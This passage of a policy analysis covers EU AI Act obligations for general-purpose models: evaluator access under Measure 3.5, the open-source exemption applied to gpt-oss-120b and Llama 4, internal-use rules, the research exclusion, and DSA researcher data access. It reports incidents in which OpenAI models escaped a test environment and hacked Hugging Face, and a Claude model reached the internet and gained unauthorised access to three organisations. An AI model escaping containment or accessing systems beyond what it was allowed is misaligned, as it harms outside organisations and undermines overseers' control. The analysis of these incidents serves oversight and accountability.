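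A company can hardly use the first exception for a model that clearly outperforms its predecessors, because the comparison depends partly on benchmark scores. The second is easier to abuse, because a company could offer a short contract with harsh publication terms, receive no acceptable applications and report that it found nobody. Under the code, companies should start searching early, and the AI Office could ask to see the terms they offered. But there are few qualified evaluators, so a company that searches honestly might also fail to find one.

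Under the code, evaluators should get adequate time and access, which can include access to a model's internals where appropriate. What counts as appropriate is open to argument, and Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels partly to settle this.

Companies make a separate promise under Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). After release, they give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria they use to assess applications, and may not train models on the evaluators' questions or the resulting answers without permission. This is the closest thing in the EU system to a public route into a restricted model, but the company still chooses whom to admit, and "adequate" could mean few evaluators or many.

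The same measure contains the promise not to retaliate against evaluators, and it limits companies' control over publication. Evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company cannot normally delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. It can delay publication longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. An evaluator admitted under this measure would have a stronger position than METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI had to approve METR's text. But METR tested Sol before release under a separate contract, and it is doubtful whether the measure covers such work.

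### What the public gets to read

Signatories must send the AI Office a detailed report on each model before they put it on the EU market. The report includes the model's standing instructions, the company's reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and how outside evaluators influenced the decision. The company must also define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. An auditor with this report could check many claims that cannot be checked from published safety frameworks alone.

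The public is entitled to much less. Companies should publish high-level summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when needed to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A signatory with no public safety framework, such as Mistral in June 2026, has therefore not necessarily broken the code. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their frameworks whether or not publication would reduce risk.

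The code is stronger on record-keeping. Companies must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, so the evidence should exist if the Commission asks for it later. New York dropped a similar requirement from its law.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, welcomed the rules on outside evaluation but wanted them strengthened. Its *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* asks for "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators" and more detail on when companies should publish summaries and what these should contain. The safe harbor provisions matter most to uninvited testers, because the existing promise may not protect them.

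### Which open-source models are exempt

The Act exempts some open-source models from part of its rules. Under *Article 53*, their providers do not have to write technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results for the authorities, or documentation for companies that build products on the model. Those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. All these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because releasing a model under an open licence does not reveal what the developer trained it on.

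To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model, and the provider may not charge for any of this. The Commission's guidelines accept licences that require users to credit the author or to keep the same terms when they redistribute the model, so both permissive and copyleft licences can qualify. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires large users to obtain a separate licence.

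Unlike the Open Source Initiative's definition, the Commission's test allows an open-source licence to forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups. A licence with a narrow ban on weapons development could therefore count as open source under EU law but not under the Initiative's definition.

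The test can be illustrated with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is under Apache 2.0, and Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released under its own licence in April 2025.

| Condition | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may obtain it | Yes | No; Meta withholds the licence from individuals and companies based in the EU |
| Anyone may use it | Yes, if OpenAI's usage policy adds no more than reasonable safety limits | No; companies that had more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence |
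| Users may change and redistribute it | Yes | Yes, for those whom the licence covers, on Meta's conditions |
| Weights are public | Yes | Yes, after the user accepts Meta's terms |
| Rough training computation | 4 × 10²⁴ operations | 2 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Exempt | Probably | No |

The computation figures come from two formulas in the guidelines. OpenAI reports in its model card that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. Multiplying this by 3,600 seconds per hour, a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent gives about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. For Maverick, multiplying six by the 17 billion parameters in use and about 22 trillion training tokens gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴. Both estimates are below 10²⁵. OpenAI's true figure could be higher, because providers must also count the computation used to generate private synthetic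 training data.

The user limit alone disqualifies Meta's licence from the exemption, since the Commission's guidelines list this kind of clause as an example of what is not allowed. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A model with systemic risk loses the exemption even if its licence meets the conditions. The exemption rests partly on the idea that open models are already transparent, but public documentation does not stop an attacker from misusing a dangerous model. According to Recital 112 of the Act, a provider may also find it harder to take the necessary measures once an open-source model has been released. METR's review of gpt-oss showed that open weights do not reveal a company's thresholds or its reasons for a release. The Act's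 documentation could help the authorities examine both, which weakens the argument that a provider deserves lighter duties because outsiders can test an open model better than a closed one.

A company that restricts access to its model cannot use the exemption, which requires public weights. Publishing test software or a safeguard classifier under the MIT licence does not change this, because the Commission looks at the licence on the general-purpose model itself.

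### Models that never reach a European customer

Most of a provider's duties depend on whether it has placed a model on the EU market. Selling access through an API to one vetted European bank is enough, so a provider cannot avoid the Act by restricting a release. Models that only a company's own staff use are harder to classify. The guidelines treat internal use as placing on the market if the model is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU.

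The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes that does not cover models with systemic risk. This suggests that the most capable internal models fall under the Act. A company in San Francisco could argue that it has supplied nothing in Europe, because the Act defines both "placing on the market" and "putting into service" as happening in the EU. That argument seems strong for a model that only Californian staff use for experiments, but weaker if the same model runs part of a service with European customers.

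A company can also sell a model only outside the EU. Suppose an American developer sells a model to an American software firm, which builds it into a product offered in Germany. Under the guidelines, the developer counts as the model's provider in the EU unless it has clearly and unequivocally ruled out such use. If it has, the software firm takes on the provider's duties, although it may know little about how the developer trained the model. The Commission would then have to seek documents and access from the software firm, which may be unable to provide either.

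Meta's regional exclusion for Llama 4 is probably too narrow for this purpose, because it still lets end users in the EU use products that contain the model. An American firm could therefore bring Llama 4 to European consumers with Meta's permission, and Meta would remain the provider.

### The research exemption and the two inquiries

The Act also excludes two kinds of research, described in *Recital 25* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The first exclusion covers models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The second covers research, testing and development before a model is put into service or placed on the market. A company that intends to sell a model would probably not qualify for the first exclusion, but could use the second for tests before release.

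In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reported another incident that summer, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to the Euronews article *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the office's first requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

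By 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations in December or January. Neither company has been found to have broken the Act.

The companies' best defence is that both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiries as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Some lawyers doubt that it does. If they are right, the Act would not apply during some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development, when the model is new and its safeguards are unfinished.

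The Commission has at least two possible replies. One, raised by Bloomberg's sources, is that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The guidelines support this approach, because they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run and require providers to assess its risks continuously from then on. On this view, a company that sells a model in the EU is responsible for how it handled the model's risks before the sale. However, guidelines cannot remove an exclusion that legislators wrote into the Act.

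The other reply is that Article 2(8), which contains the testing exclusion, does not extend it to "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did harm real organisations. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and the companies can say they planned no such trial. The exclusion would help them less if the model was already on the European market at the time.

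The Commission's requests show that officials can ask for test logs and containment plans that no outsider could demand. A court ruling on the exclusion would decide how early in a model's life officials can enforce such requests. An auditor should not treat the inquiries as evidence that the companies' safety frameworks failed, or wait for the Commission to publish its file.

### What researchers get under the Digital Services Act

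Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), gives researchers themselves a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers who study risks such as disinformation or harm to children can apply for unpublished data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. A national authority, not the platform, decides whether they qualify. The platform may ask the authority to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets, but must propose another way to provide suitable data.

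The code of practice offers AI evaluators a weaker version of this.

| | DSA, unpublished platform data | AI code of practice, Measure 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Independent researchers at research organisations | Evaluators who meet the company's published criteria |
| Who decides | A national authority | The company |
| What they can study | Data relevant to systemic risks in the EU | Models on the market, including versions with few safeguards |
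| Publication | Researchers must commit to publishing results free of charge | Evaluators may publish, normally after at most 30 business days |
| Force | Law, with fines of up to 6 percent of turnover | Voluntary promise, which can help show compliance with the AI Act |

Researchers' right to data under the DSA is legally binding but has been slow to work. The Act began to bind the largest platforms in August 2023, but the procedure for requesting unpublished data started only in October 2025, after the Commission had adopted detailed rules. That month the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain even public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, for example by banning automated collection in its terms of service. Researchers thus waited more than two years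 for the first penalty. A study of a particular election can lose much of its value in that time, and an AI model may be obsolete before such a dispute ends.

The DSA could apply to some AI products. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, far above the threshold for a very large search engine. If the Commission designates such a service, researchers can apply for data about what its users see. The data would help someone studying election advice, but would not give a tester access to the underlying model without its filters.

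Copying the DSA system into the AI Act would mean that AI companies no longer control who examines them. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers could use this control to favour friendly research. Companies could fairly object that a model without safeguards is more dangerous if misused than most platform data. An authority could address this by vetting researchers and having them work on the company's own servers, an arrangement the code already allows. The authority would need technical staff to judge the requests and would have to decide in weeks rather than years.

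For now, researchers cannot appeal to such an authority when an AI company denies them access. Article 89 of the AI Act allows companies that build products on a model to lodge a formal complaint against its provider, but does not give researchers the same right. Researchers can send their evidence to the AI Office or try to persuade the scientific panel to issue a warning, which could lead the office to evaluate the model.
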